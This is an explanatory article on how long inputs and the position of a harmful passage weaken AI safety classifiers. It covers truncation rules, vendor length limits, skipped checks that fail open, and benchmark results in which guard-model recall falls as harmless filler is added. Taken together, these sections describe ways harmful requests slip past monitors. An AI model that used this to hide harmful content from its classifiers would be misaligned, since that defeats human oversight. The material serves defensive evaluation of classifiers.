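# How the Position of Harmful Content Affects Safety Classifiers

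## How a safety classifier reads an input

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that build products on large language models use one to screen what users send, what the model writes, or both. Depending on the label, the application may block a message, route it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, or log it for human review, which are the options listed in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The label should depend only on what the text means, but a classifier may flag a harmful request that arrives on its own and miss the same request inside a long report. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) links this to the fact that developers train and test these classifiers almost entirely on short text, while the prompts and replies that need checking keep getting longer.

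The harmful passage, which some papers call the needle, is the text that should trigger the classifier. The harmless text around it is filler, or the haystack.

### Tokens, turns and templates

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. A common English word is often a single token and a rare one takes several, so 5,000 words come to somewhat more than 5,000 tokens. Some papers measure length in words and others in tokens, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

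A conversation consists of turns, each with a role: the user, the assistant (the model), or the system (the developer's standing instructions). Software joins all the messages into a single prompt, according to *Messages and Special Tokens*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. It does this with a chat template, which inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends. Another Hugging Face guide, *Chat templates*, warns that the wrong control tokens make a model drastically worse. It also describes an optional marker at the end of the prompt that marks where the reply should start. As the conversation continues, a request from the first turn sits further from the end of the prompt.

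Classifiers built on language models wrap the text in a template. The template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) starts with the task and a list of unsafe categories, followed by the conversation and an instruction to assess only the last message from the user or from the agent. Because the template adds text before and after the conversation, a harmful passage at the very start or end of a user's message is not at the start or end of the classifier's input.

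A classifier needs only the prompt in the conversation slot to judge a prompt, but to judge a reply it usually gets both, because a reply such as "yes, twice a day" means little without the question. Some classifiers, including *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also accept a reply alone. When both are present, the prompt can affect the verdict on the reply. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, a harmful prompt made the classifier more likely to call the reply harmful, whether or not it was, while a safe prompt had little effect. Leaving out the reply also hurts performance. The best classifier in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) owed almost all of its performance to the reply, though its training had always included one.

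### Four kinds of classifier

**Short-window encoders.** An encoder is a language model that turns text into a label or a set of numbers without generating text. One example is Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It takes a string, with no template, and returns a score. In Meta's demonstration, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a blunt order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The model is designed to detect jailbreaks (messages written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in outside material that the model reads), not harmful subject matter in general. Its context window, the most it can read at once, is 512 tokens, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts.

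A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or replies. Later guard models followed the design of *Llama Guard*, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) developed at Meta. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 human-labelled prompts and replies, and kept the rest for evaluation. Each input contains a policy, a statement of whether the user or the agent is under review, the conversation and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories it violates.

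A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its output. The guard model computes this probability at the last token of the input, which Chen and colleagues call the decision token. Information from earlier in a long document must reach that position to affect the verdict.

Later guard models vary this scheme. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", and a streaming version that checks a reply token by token during generation. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take any policy the developer writes and reason in text before giving a verdict. The model in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how probable the text is given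 each label, "unsafe" and "safe". Its score is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities, so every token of the text under review contributes directly to the result.

A **prompted classifier** is a general language model that classifies text using only instructions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, append the text to a fixed detection prompt, send it to one of Google's Gemini models and parse the answer, which gives a verdict but no score. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, define a toxic sentence in their prompt, give four examples and ask for yes or no, with "no" as the answer in case of doubt. For long inputs, they number the sentences and ask for the numbers of the toxic ones. This is harder than the task most classifiers face, because the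 model has to identify which sentences are harmful, not just whether any are.

**Probes.** While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the activations of the model they want to watch. In the simplest version, each token's activations x get a score by multiplication with a list of learned weights w, and the probe averages these over the n tokens:

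score = σ( b + (1/n) · Σ w·x )

Here b is a learned constant and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Combining per-token scores is called pooling, and averaging is only one way to do it. A probe costs very little to run because the watched model produces the activations anyway, whereas running a second, equally capable model on every message could double the total cost. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted classifier.

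### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To turn a score into a label, the system flags every input that scores above a threshold. The table shows a hypothetical classifier's results at three thresholds on 1,000 inputs, 100 of which are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful inputs flagged (of 100) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 900) | Unsafe recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
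| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |

Unsafe recall is the fraction of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are harmful. F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

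F1 is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it shows little about what kind of mistakes they make. The last two rows have the same F1, yet the classifier misses 20 harmful inputs in one and 40 in the other. F1 also depends on the share of test inputs that are harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama 3 on a set of online comments, about 11% of them toxic, and measured an F1 of 44%. When they removed harmless comments until the two groups were equal in size, F1 rose to 86%. Recall was 98% in both tests.

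Users of Qwen3Guard, for example, can adjust this trade-off by counting "controversial" inputs as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On 256-word inputs, the eight-billion-parameter version has 88% unsafe recall and 15% false positives in strict mode, compared with 57% and 4% in loose mode, based on figures from Chen and colleagues. The threshold also affects how much position matters. If moving a passage slightly lowers the request's score, a request that scored far above the threshold keeps its unsafe label, but a borderline one loses it. The same drop in score can therefore reduce recall sharply at one threshold and hardly at all at another.

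### Attention

Attention is the operation by which tokens in a language model exchange information. At each layer, every token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it and from itself. The model first computes a match score s between the token and each candidate, and then converts the match scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k), with the sum over all candidates k

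The weights are positive and sum to one, so weight given to filler reduces the share left for the harmful passage. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful passage gets ten times the weight of a filler token. The passage then gets 53% of the attention in a 500-token input but only 9% in a 5,000-token input, even though the match scores are the same. Actual models compute many such averages in parallel (each is a "head") in each of dozens of layers, and some heads pick out harmful text much better than others. Adding filler therefore tends to lower recall, but the size of the loss has to be measured.

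The first few tokens of an input tend to receive a lot of attention weight even when they mean nothing. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews the work on these "attention sinks". Most guard models also attend only to earlier text, so later text can't affect how they process a passage at the start. Encoders like Prompt Guard attend in both directions. Lek and colleagues attribute part of guard models' position sensitivity to one-way attention, and they show a prompt in which moving the phrase "credit card details" can reverse the verdict. This is a single example, with no measure of how often such reversals occur.

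### Four quantities that change together

Adding text to an input changes up to four things at once: the harmful passage's distance from the start, its distance from the decision token, the total length of the input, and the passage's share of that length. The table gives these values for a 50-word harmful request, first alone and then at three places in a document totaling 5,000 words, including the request. It leaves out the classifier's template, which adds a fixed amount of text at each end.

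| Where the request sits | Words before it | Words after it, up to the decision token | Total length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| First | 0 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Midway | 2,475 | 2,475 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Last | 4,950 | 0 | 5,000 | 1% |

Moving the harmful request from the beginning of the input to the middle or end changes its distance from the start and from the decision token, but not the input's length or the request's share of it. Each word of distance added on one side is removed from the other. If recall is better when the request comes first than when it comes last, the comparison cannot show whether closeness to the start helped or closeness to the decision token hurt.

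Going from the bare request to the long document changes more. If all the filler comes after the request, only the request's distance from the start stays the same, and if it all comes before, only the distance from the decision token stays the same. The length and the harmful share of the text change in both cases. As long as the request stays at 50 words, they can't vary independently, because the share is 50 divided by the length. Separating them requires changing the amount of harmful text. For example, 500 harmful words in a document of 50,000 also make up 1%, at ten times the length.

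Which quantity matters most depends on the classifier. If an encoder reads only the first 512 tokens, the request's distance from the start determines whether it is read at all. A probe that averages over tokens is affected mainly by the request's share of the input. A guard model may be sensitive to all four quantities.

### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models answer a question when given up to 30 documents, one of which contains the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, where GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse than with no documents. The result led to "needle in a haystack" tests, which move a target through a long text. Safety researchers later used the same design with a harmful passage as the target.

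The original effect has shrunk in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 documents in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points for the four largest models, including GPT-5.2, and 6.8 points for the smallest. Even the smaller gaps may be partly noise, because the best of five results always exceeds the worst unless all five are equal.

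The problem returns on harder tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed math problems in the middle or at the end of long inputs. When the filler consisted of other, unanswered math problems, all four of the newest models they tested lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. In their earlier set of five models, about three quarters of the wrong answers from the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, so those models had often solved the wrong problem. A safety classifier has to notice whether something harmful is present, rather than answer a question, and it is usually a much smaller model. Most of the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested have seven to nine billion parameters. We therefore can't assume that either the small or the large gaps found in 2026 carry over to safety classifiers.

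## Text the classifier never reads

A classifier can miss a harmful passage because truncation removed it before the classifier ran. After the tokenizer splits the text, software compares the number of tokens with a limit, either the model's context window or a lower number the developer chose. If there are too many tokens, the software drops the excess, usually from one end. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) describes truncation as the usual way to handle overlong text with BERT, a widely used encoder with a 512-token window, and similar models. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is one of these BERT-like models.

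After truncation, the classifier scores the shortened text as usual, because nothing in its input shows that text is missing. If the cut removes the whole harmful passage, the classifier receives only filler and flags it about as often as it flags harmless text of that kind. Recall therefore drops in a single step at the cutoff, while other position effects can be gradual.

The limit covers everything in the input, including what the software adds. BERT uses two of its 512 slots for markers at the start and end, which leaves 510 for the text. A guard model's template takes up more room. If the software cuts the prompt after filling in the template, cutting from the end can remove the template's closing instruction and possibly the newest message, and cutting from the start can remove the list of unsafe categories.

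### Keeping the head, the tail or both

Before long context windows were common, researchers who classified documents with BERT had to choose which 510 tokens to keep. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) compared three rules for making that choice, using film reviews from IMDb and Chinese news articles from Sogou. They reasoned that the key information in an article is usually at the beginning and end.

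| Rule | Tokens kept | Error rate, film reviews | Error rate, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | First 510 | 5.63% | 2.58% |
| Tail | Last 510 | 5.44% | 3.17% |
| Head and tail | First 128 and last 382 | 5.42% | 2.43% |

Keeping both ends of the text did best on both sets, but not by much. On the film reviews, it made about 50 fewer errors in 25,000 test reviews than keeping only the head. Only 13% of the reviews were longer than 512 tokens, so for most of them it made no difference which part was kept. Among the news articles, 46% were over that limit, and keeping only the tail caused about 44 more errors in 6,000 articles than keeping both ends.

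Later work did not settle on one rule. In *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024), keeping the first 70 tokens beat every other truncation method and nearly matched the full text, with an F1 of 0.778 against 0.786. The paper attributes the disagreement with Sun and colleagues to the type of document or the length of the cut. The type of document also mattered in *DocBERT* (2019), where a lower token limit hardly affected the results on Reuters news, but BERT with a limit of 256 tokens did worse on film reviews than a much smaller network of an older type. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) points out that the first 512 tokens do not always contain the key information. It supplements them with up to 512 tokens of other sentences, chosen either by a ranking algorithm or at random.

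Performance on truncated film reviews and news articles is a poor guide to safety classification. A film reviewer usually makes the verdict clear several times, and almost any paragraph of a news article reveals its topic, so part of the text is often enough. But a harmful request may be one sentence in an otherwise harmless document, and if truncation removes that sentence, the remaining text won't reveal the request.

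Suppose an encoder with a 512-token window receives a 3,000-token input that contains one harmful 50-token passage. The table shows how much of the passage each rule keeps, depending on where the passage starts.

| Rule | Tokens read | Starts at token 100 | Starts at token 1,500 | Starts at token 2,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1–510 | All | None | None |
| Tail | 2,491–3,000 | None | None | All |
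| Head and tail | 1–128 and 2,619–3,000 | First 29 tokens | None | All |

Each rule keeps 17% of the input, and none keeps the passage in the middle. Keeping both ends cuts the early passage at token 128, leaving 29 tokens that may or may not be enough for the classifier to recognize the harm. If the passage were equally likely to start anywhere, keeping only the head or only the tail would preserve all of it 16% of the time. Keeping both ends would preserve it 14% of the time, because two cuts can split the passage instead of one. Changing the rule changes which tokens go unread, but not how many. Reducing that number requires a longer window or scanning the input in chunks.

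### The limits that vendors publish

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a 2024 guide to a service that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, gives a maximum of 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and the same for documents. Longer input produces an error. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, the reference for a tool that detects hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, also gives a limit of 10,000 characters. That is about 2,500 tokens at four characters per token, a common estimate for English.

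Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and replies, sets a separate token limit for each filter. As of November 2026, Google Cloud lists 65,536 tokens for three of them: prompt injection and jailbreaks, "responsible AI" (which includes hate speech and harassment), and child sexual abuse material. The filter for sensitive data accepts about 130,000 tokens of English. Older copies of the page give 10,000 tokens for the first three filters, but the higher limit took effect on August 25, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. The prompt injection filter's limit grew about 33-fold in 15 months, from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 that July and then to 65,536.

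Some of Model Armor's limits are not based on tokens. The service skips files larger than 4 MB and checks only the first 256 links in a text. Text that an application streams to the service in real time has no token limit.

OpenAI publishes no comparable figure. *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, gives a 20 MB limit for image files but no maximum length for text and no advice on long inputs. The model's page, *omni-moderation*, lists no context window. The only limit it gives is on how many tokens a customer can send per minute, from 10,000 on the lowest tiers to 500,000 on the highest. Developers can't tell from these pages whether the service reads a 50,000-token document in full, truncates it or splits it.

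Users of an earlier OpenAI moderation model discussed the same uncertainty in a forum thread, *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input* (2024). One recalled reading in older documentation that the service split long text internally and reported the highest score. That user had also received a response to an input of 2.5 million tokens. Another kept getting a rate-limit error for a text of only 6,872 characters, even after waiting five minutes, and later linked such errors to non-Latin characters. A collaborator had handled the problem by deleting the last tenth of the text after each error and trying again. After three errors, this method has removed 27% of the text, all from the end. The application itself truncates the text, whatever the service's limit is, and the verdict it finally receives looks normal.

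### "No match found" and "execution skipped"

Exceeding a limit is less dangerous if the application is notified. In mid-2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* still warned that text over the limit would reduce accuracy without causing an error. Google added a separate result for such cases in July 2025, and each filter now has three main outcomes.

| Result | Length of input | What it means |
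|---|---|---|
| MATCH_FOUND | Any | The filter detected something |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | Within the limit | The filter checked the text and detected nothing |
| EXECUTION_SKIPPED | Over the limit | The filter reports no match, but did not complete a check of the whole text |

"No match found" is evidence that a text is harmless, and its strength depends on the filter's recall, but "Execution skipped" is no evidence either way. Suppose an application receives 100 harmful prompts, and in 30 of them the harmful passage is in a part that the filter didn't read. If the filter catches 80% of the other 70, it catches 56 prompts. An application that treats "skipped" as "no match" then has a recall of 56%, though a test on short prompts, which the filter reads in full, would still show 80%.

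The format of the response makes this mistake easy. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the technical reference for what Model Armor returns, lists only two overall results, "match found" and "no match found", and defines the second as meaning that the input passed all filters. Other fields give each filter's execution state and a summary, which reads SUCCESS if all filters ran, PARTIAL if some did not, and FAILURE if none did. The reference does not specify which overall result accompanies a skipped check, so an application needs to read the summary field as well.

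A skipped result can even hide a detection. In September 2026, Google began offering exclusion rules, which let developers list words or patterns that should not trigger a filter. Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If the input is longer and a filter finds a match that no rule covers in that first part, the filter returns "execution skipped" because it can't confirm whether a rule would have excluded the match.

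Other services may not signal the problem at all. In *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, J C (2025) tested a Microsoft tool that checks whether source material supports a model's answer. The documented limit was 7,500 characters, but the tool returned a correct positive result with 750 characters, a negative one with 751, and an error only with 7,501. An application could not have distinguished those negative results from real ones. This is a single user's report about a preview version, and J C did not know whether the software or the documentation was wrong.

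### Blocking or allowing unscanned input

When an application learns that a check did not finish, it can block the input (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

Suppose an application receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 200 are too long to scan, and two of those 200 are harmful. Blocking all 200 stops the two harmful inputs but also 198 harmless ones. This adds about two percentage points to the false-positive rate, and all the added false positives affect people who work with long documents. Allowing all 200 avoids those false positives but lets the two harmful inputs through. That number could rise if people with harmful requests learn that the application does not scan long inputs.

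Google chose to fail open in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which gives businesses access to Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform continues without screening if Model Armor is not available in the region, can't be reached or has an internal error. Google acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and replies. The list of conditions doesn't include text over the token limit, so it is unclear how the platform handles it. The integration also doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, so developers have to call Model Armor directly to screen them.

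An unblocked reply therefore doesn't prove that screening took place. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, points this out in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* and advises developers to turn on logging and count skipped and failed checks separately from clean results.

*Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes AISIX, a gateway that relays traffic between applications and models. By default, AISIX fails closed, meaning it blocks a request if Microsoft's content check fails or times out. AISIX also never truncates text. It sends long text in sequence, in chunks of up to 10,000 characters, with no cap on the number of chunks and no overall deadline. This can delay requests with long text. A document of 200,000 characters needs at least 20 calls, which would take six seconds at 0.3 seconds each.

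OpenAI leaves the choice to the developer. Its moderation result can contain an error instead of scores, and OpenAI's sample code stops the program when that happens. If a developer catches the error and lets the program continue, the application fails open, perhaps unintentionally. Applications can also send unscanned inputs to a slower classifier with a longer window or to a human reviewer. This avoids blocking every unscanned input or letting them all through, but the extra checks cost money and make the user wait.

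### Advertised and trained length

A long context window prevents truncation, but a model may accept far more text than it was trained to judge. According to its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0*, a guard model with three billion parameters that Mistral published in 2026, supports 256,000 tokens in theory. But Mistral trained it on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within this range. The card's sample command for running the model sets the maximum at 32,768 tokens, and the card lists very long documents among the inputs that reduce reliability.

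A developer who relied on the larger number could submit a 200,000-token report and receive a score with no warning, although the input is more than six times as long as anything the model was trained on. A check for truncation would find no problem, because the software would not have cut any text. The card breaks down accuracy by benchmark, language and type of content, but not by input length, so readers cannot tell how much recall the model loses between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, or whether recall is already lower at 30,000 tokens than at 300.

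## How harmless text dilutes a harmful passage

Even a classifier that reads every token misses more harmful passages when harmless text surrounds them. This may be due to dilution, meaning the passage is harder to detect because it makes up a smaller share of the input. The classifier may also work less well on long inputs, whatever they contain. Chen and colleagues measured the drop in detection in 13 guard models and designed a control to separate the two causes.

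### The test inputs

The SafetyNIAH benchmark (NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack") takes its passages from 17 existing safety test sets. The passages include harmful and harmless prompts and replies, and they keep their original labels. Most are short, with average lengths ranging from 8 words for the prompts in one set to 272 for the replies in another.

The researchers made filler from 500,000 sampled English Wikipedia articles, joining their sentences into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. They ran several guard models on every chunk, once as a prompt and once as a reply, and discarded any chunk that a model flagged in either role. Without this step, a model could have flagged filler about a war or a drug, and the test would have counted that as detecting the harmful passage. But the filter also removed borderline text, which ordinary documents contain.

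The inputs come in eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. Each length has its own sample of 1,100 harmful and 800 harmless passages. Every passage appears once in random filler and once in filler on a similar topic, which makes 3,800 inputs per length and 30,400 in total. The passage is at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The results in this section are averages over these positions. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of the shortest inputs and 0.3% of the longest.

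The 13 guard models have between 4 billion and 20 billion parameters. Two of them are versions of Qwen3Guard, and Chen and colleagues scored each in both strict and loose mode, so there are 15 sets of results.

### Recall at each length

The table shows unsafe recall for eight of the 15 and the average for all 15. The last column gives the percentage of answers at 32,768 words that did not follow the required format and so could not count as verdicts.

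| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.5% |
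| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | |

Average recall fell by 29 percentage points by 4,096 words and by 50 points overall. Recall also fell when the filler was conversation, code or Chinese text.

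Longer inputs hurt some models much more than others. On 256-word inputs, WildGuard did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but on the longest inputs it caught only two of 2,200 harmful passages, while gpt-oss-safeguard still caught more than two thirds. Neither size nor reasoning before the verdict explains the difference. At 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss-safeguard is the largest model in the test, but the second largest, Llama Guard 4, fell from 55.5% to 7.3%. GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning also reason before giving a verdict, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, but they lost 44 and 63 points.

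Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every model. NemotronGuard V2 improved from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768, too large a change to be chance with 2,200 harmful inputs at each length. NemotronGuard V3 rose from 14.1% to 16.9% over the last doubling of length. Llama Guard 4 rose by 0.3 points, but that is only seven inputs and could easily be noise.

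### False positives

The average false-positive rate fell only slightly, from 13.3% at 256 words to 12.0% at 32,768. (Chen and colleagues report a 1.3-point decline in safe recall, the fraction of harmless inputs that pass, but their figures for the individual models average out to a 1.3-point rise.) The rate rose for the four models that gave many unreadable answers, because the scoring counts an unreadable answer to a harmless input as a false positive. But it fell in all 11 other sets of results, by 8 points on average.

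So most models became more likely to classify any long input as safe, harmful or not. Raising the threshold for flagging inputs would have a similar effect, so the models may still be able to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, and a lower threshold might restore their recall.

Qwen3Guard-Gen's two modes act as two thresholds, which allows a rough check of how much of the decline in recall a threshold shift could explain. In strict mode on the longest inputs, the model had 33% recall and 5% false positives, compared with 57% and 4% in loose mode on the shortest. Recall was therefore 23 points lower on the long inputs at nearly the same false-positive rate. In strict mode alone, recall fell by 54 points between the shortest and longest inputs, so something like a threshold shift could account for a little over half of that decline. The rest is a loss of the ability to tell harmful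 from harmless inputs, which changing the threshold would not restore.

### Full windows and unreadable answers

ShieldGemma labelled all of the thousands of inputs at 16,384 and 32,768 words safe. Such a uniform result suggests a technical failure. Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, which has a context window of 8,192 tokens, and these inputs are at least twice that long. These results therefore show little about dilution. But ShieldGemma's recall had already fallen from 41.5% to 6.7% at 4,096 words, a length that fits in the window.

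Chen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong, so it becomes "safe" for a harmful input and "unsafe" for a harmless one. They don't report unreadable answers separately for the two groups, but WildGuard's other results imply that between 37% and 69% of its answers to the longest harmful inputs were unreadable, and that nearly all the rest were clear verdicts of "safe". An application that blocks an input when the answer is unreadable would stop the inputs with unreadable answers but not those judged "safe". For gpt-oss-safeguard, unreadable answers could account for as many as 11 of the 15 points it lost, which would make its judgment on long inputs even more stable than its recall suggests.

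Neither problem explains the overall decline. Without ShieldGemma and the four models that gave many unreadable answers, the average loss across the other ten sets of results is still 51 points. More than half of the overall loss occurred by 4,096 words (roughly 5,500 tokens), which fits within every model's window.

### Filling the input with copies

In the main test, the harmful passage's share of the input falls as the input grows, so either the smaller share or the greater length could reduce recall. As a control, Chen and colleagues filled the entire input with copies of each harmful passage, which kept the harmful share at 100% at every length. A falling share therefore cannot explain any loss of recall that remains in the control.

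| Rest of the input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

The filler averages are slightly higher than in the previous table because they leave out Qwen3Guard's loose mode. If length alone caused the decline, recall would have fallen about as much with copies as with filler, but it fell about a third as much. Assuming the two effects add up, length accounts for 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33.

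The remaining 18-point loss may come from a few models failing completely rather than from a general weakness on long inputs. A single model that drops from 85% to zero lowers a 13-model average by 6.5 points, so three such failures could account for the whole loss. ShieldGemma is a likely candidate, since its window is just as full when the text consists of copies. Chen and colleagues list window limits among the probable causes of this loss.

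However, copying the passage may hide part of the effect of length. A 100-word passage is repeated more than 300 times to fill the longest input, with copies at both the start and the end, and the classifier needs to detect only one of them. When a long input contains the passage only once, the classifier has to detect that one copy. Chen and colleagues also didn't repeat harmless passages, so a model that flags any highly repetitive text would score well on this control without recognizing the harm.

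The control also can't show why a falling share of harmful text matters. Filler could draw attention away from the harmful passage, or it could act as evidence that the input as a whole is harmless. Using copies of the passage instead of filler removes both influences at once.

Sorting the inputs by the harmful passage's share of the text gives a consistent but weaker result. When the passage made up at least half of the input, the models caught 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful replies. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 32% and 34%. But no source's harmful passages average more than 272 words, so the inputs with the smallest shares are mostly long ones. This comparison therefore again mixes the effect of share with the effect of length.

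### Share and length in other tasks

Research on question answering supports the idea that a passage's share of the text has its own effect. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) kept the filler at around 20,000 tokens and varied the length of the passage that contained the answer. All seven models they tested did worse with shorter passages. The short passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and GPT-4o answered 98% of the biomedical questions correctly from them alone. However, the longer passages also added explanations and related facts, so the models may have done better partly because they had more clues.

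Researchers disagree about whether length by itself hurts a model's performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when they blocked the model from attending to the filler while leaving every other token in its original position. Since filler the model can't attend to can't distract it, they concluded that length alone hurts performance.

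Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the masking test. Liu hid a four-digit code in a long text and asked small models of up to three billion parameters to retrieve it. For one of them, 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler did not reduce accuracy, but masking the same filler reduced it by 46 points. Masking leaves a huge gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training, so the gap may have caused the drop in accuracy. Filler in the same format as the target did reduce accuracy, especially sentences that gave a different code for the same item.

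Neutral filler is harmless in Liu's test, but filtered Wikipedia text cuts the recall of guard models by two thirds. One plausible reason is that Liu's test defines the target more precisely. Its question repeats the exact wording of the sentence the model has to find. A guard model has a list of unsafe categories, and the harmful passage may share no words with it. The match is then weaker, and a large amount of neutral text can outweigh it more easily.

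### A worked example of attention

How much filler it takes depends on the passage's advantage, meaning how much higher the match scores of its tokens are than those of filler tokens. Because attention uses the exponential of the match score, an advantage of 3 gives a token e³, or about 20 times, the weight of a filler token. For m harmful tokens with advantage a, among n filler tokens:

attention on the passage = m·eᵃ / (m·eᵃ + n)

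With 50 harmful tokens and an advantage of 3, m·eᵃ is about 1,004. The passage therefore has as much weight as 1,004 filler tokens.

| Filler tokens | Passage's share of the text | Attention on the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 33% |
| 20,000 | 0.25% | 5% |

The passage would need an advantage of 7.6 to keep 83% of the attention among 20,000 filler tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that, in general, the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

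Models can't raise the advantage indefinitely. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if match scores stay within fixed limits, the attention on any one token eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest match scores in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 across the smaller model's attention heads and 5.8 across the larger model's. A typical head could therefore realistically have an advantage of 3, but not 7.6. However, the gap reached 14.8 in one head of the smaller model, so a few heads may be able to pick out a passage at lengths where most can't.

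The example assumes that all filler tokens have the same match score. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) derives a formula for filler that mixes neutral text with text resembling the target, which takes much more attention. If a tenth of the 2,000 filler tokens had a match score 2 higher than the rest, attention on the passage would drop from 33% to 23%. Similar filler seems to have a more complicated effect in guard models, since Chen and colleagues measured slightly higher recall when the filler was on the passage's topic.

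### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues checked whether attention in real guard models behaves this way. In six of the 13 models, they measured attention from the decision token to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and attention to the filler rose. When copies of the harmful passage replaced the filler, attention to the harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256.

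The drop is smaller here than in the worked example, even though the input grew 128-fold. In that example, 100 times as much filler cut attention to about a seventeenth of its original level. So some heads apparently have an advantage well above 3.

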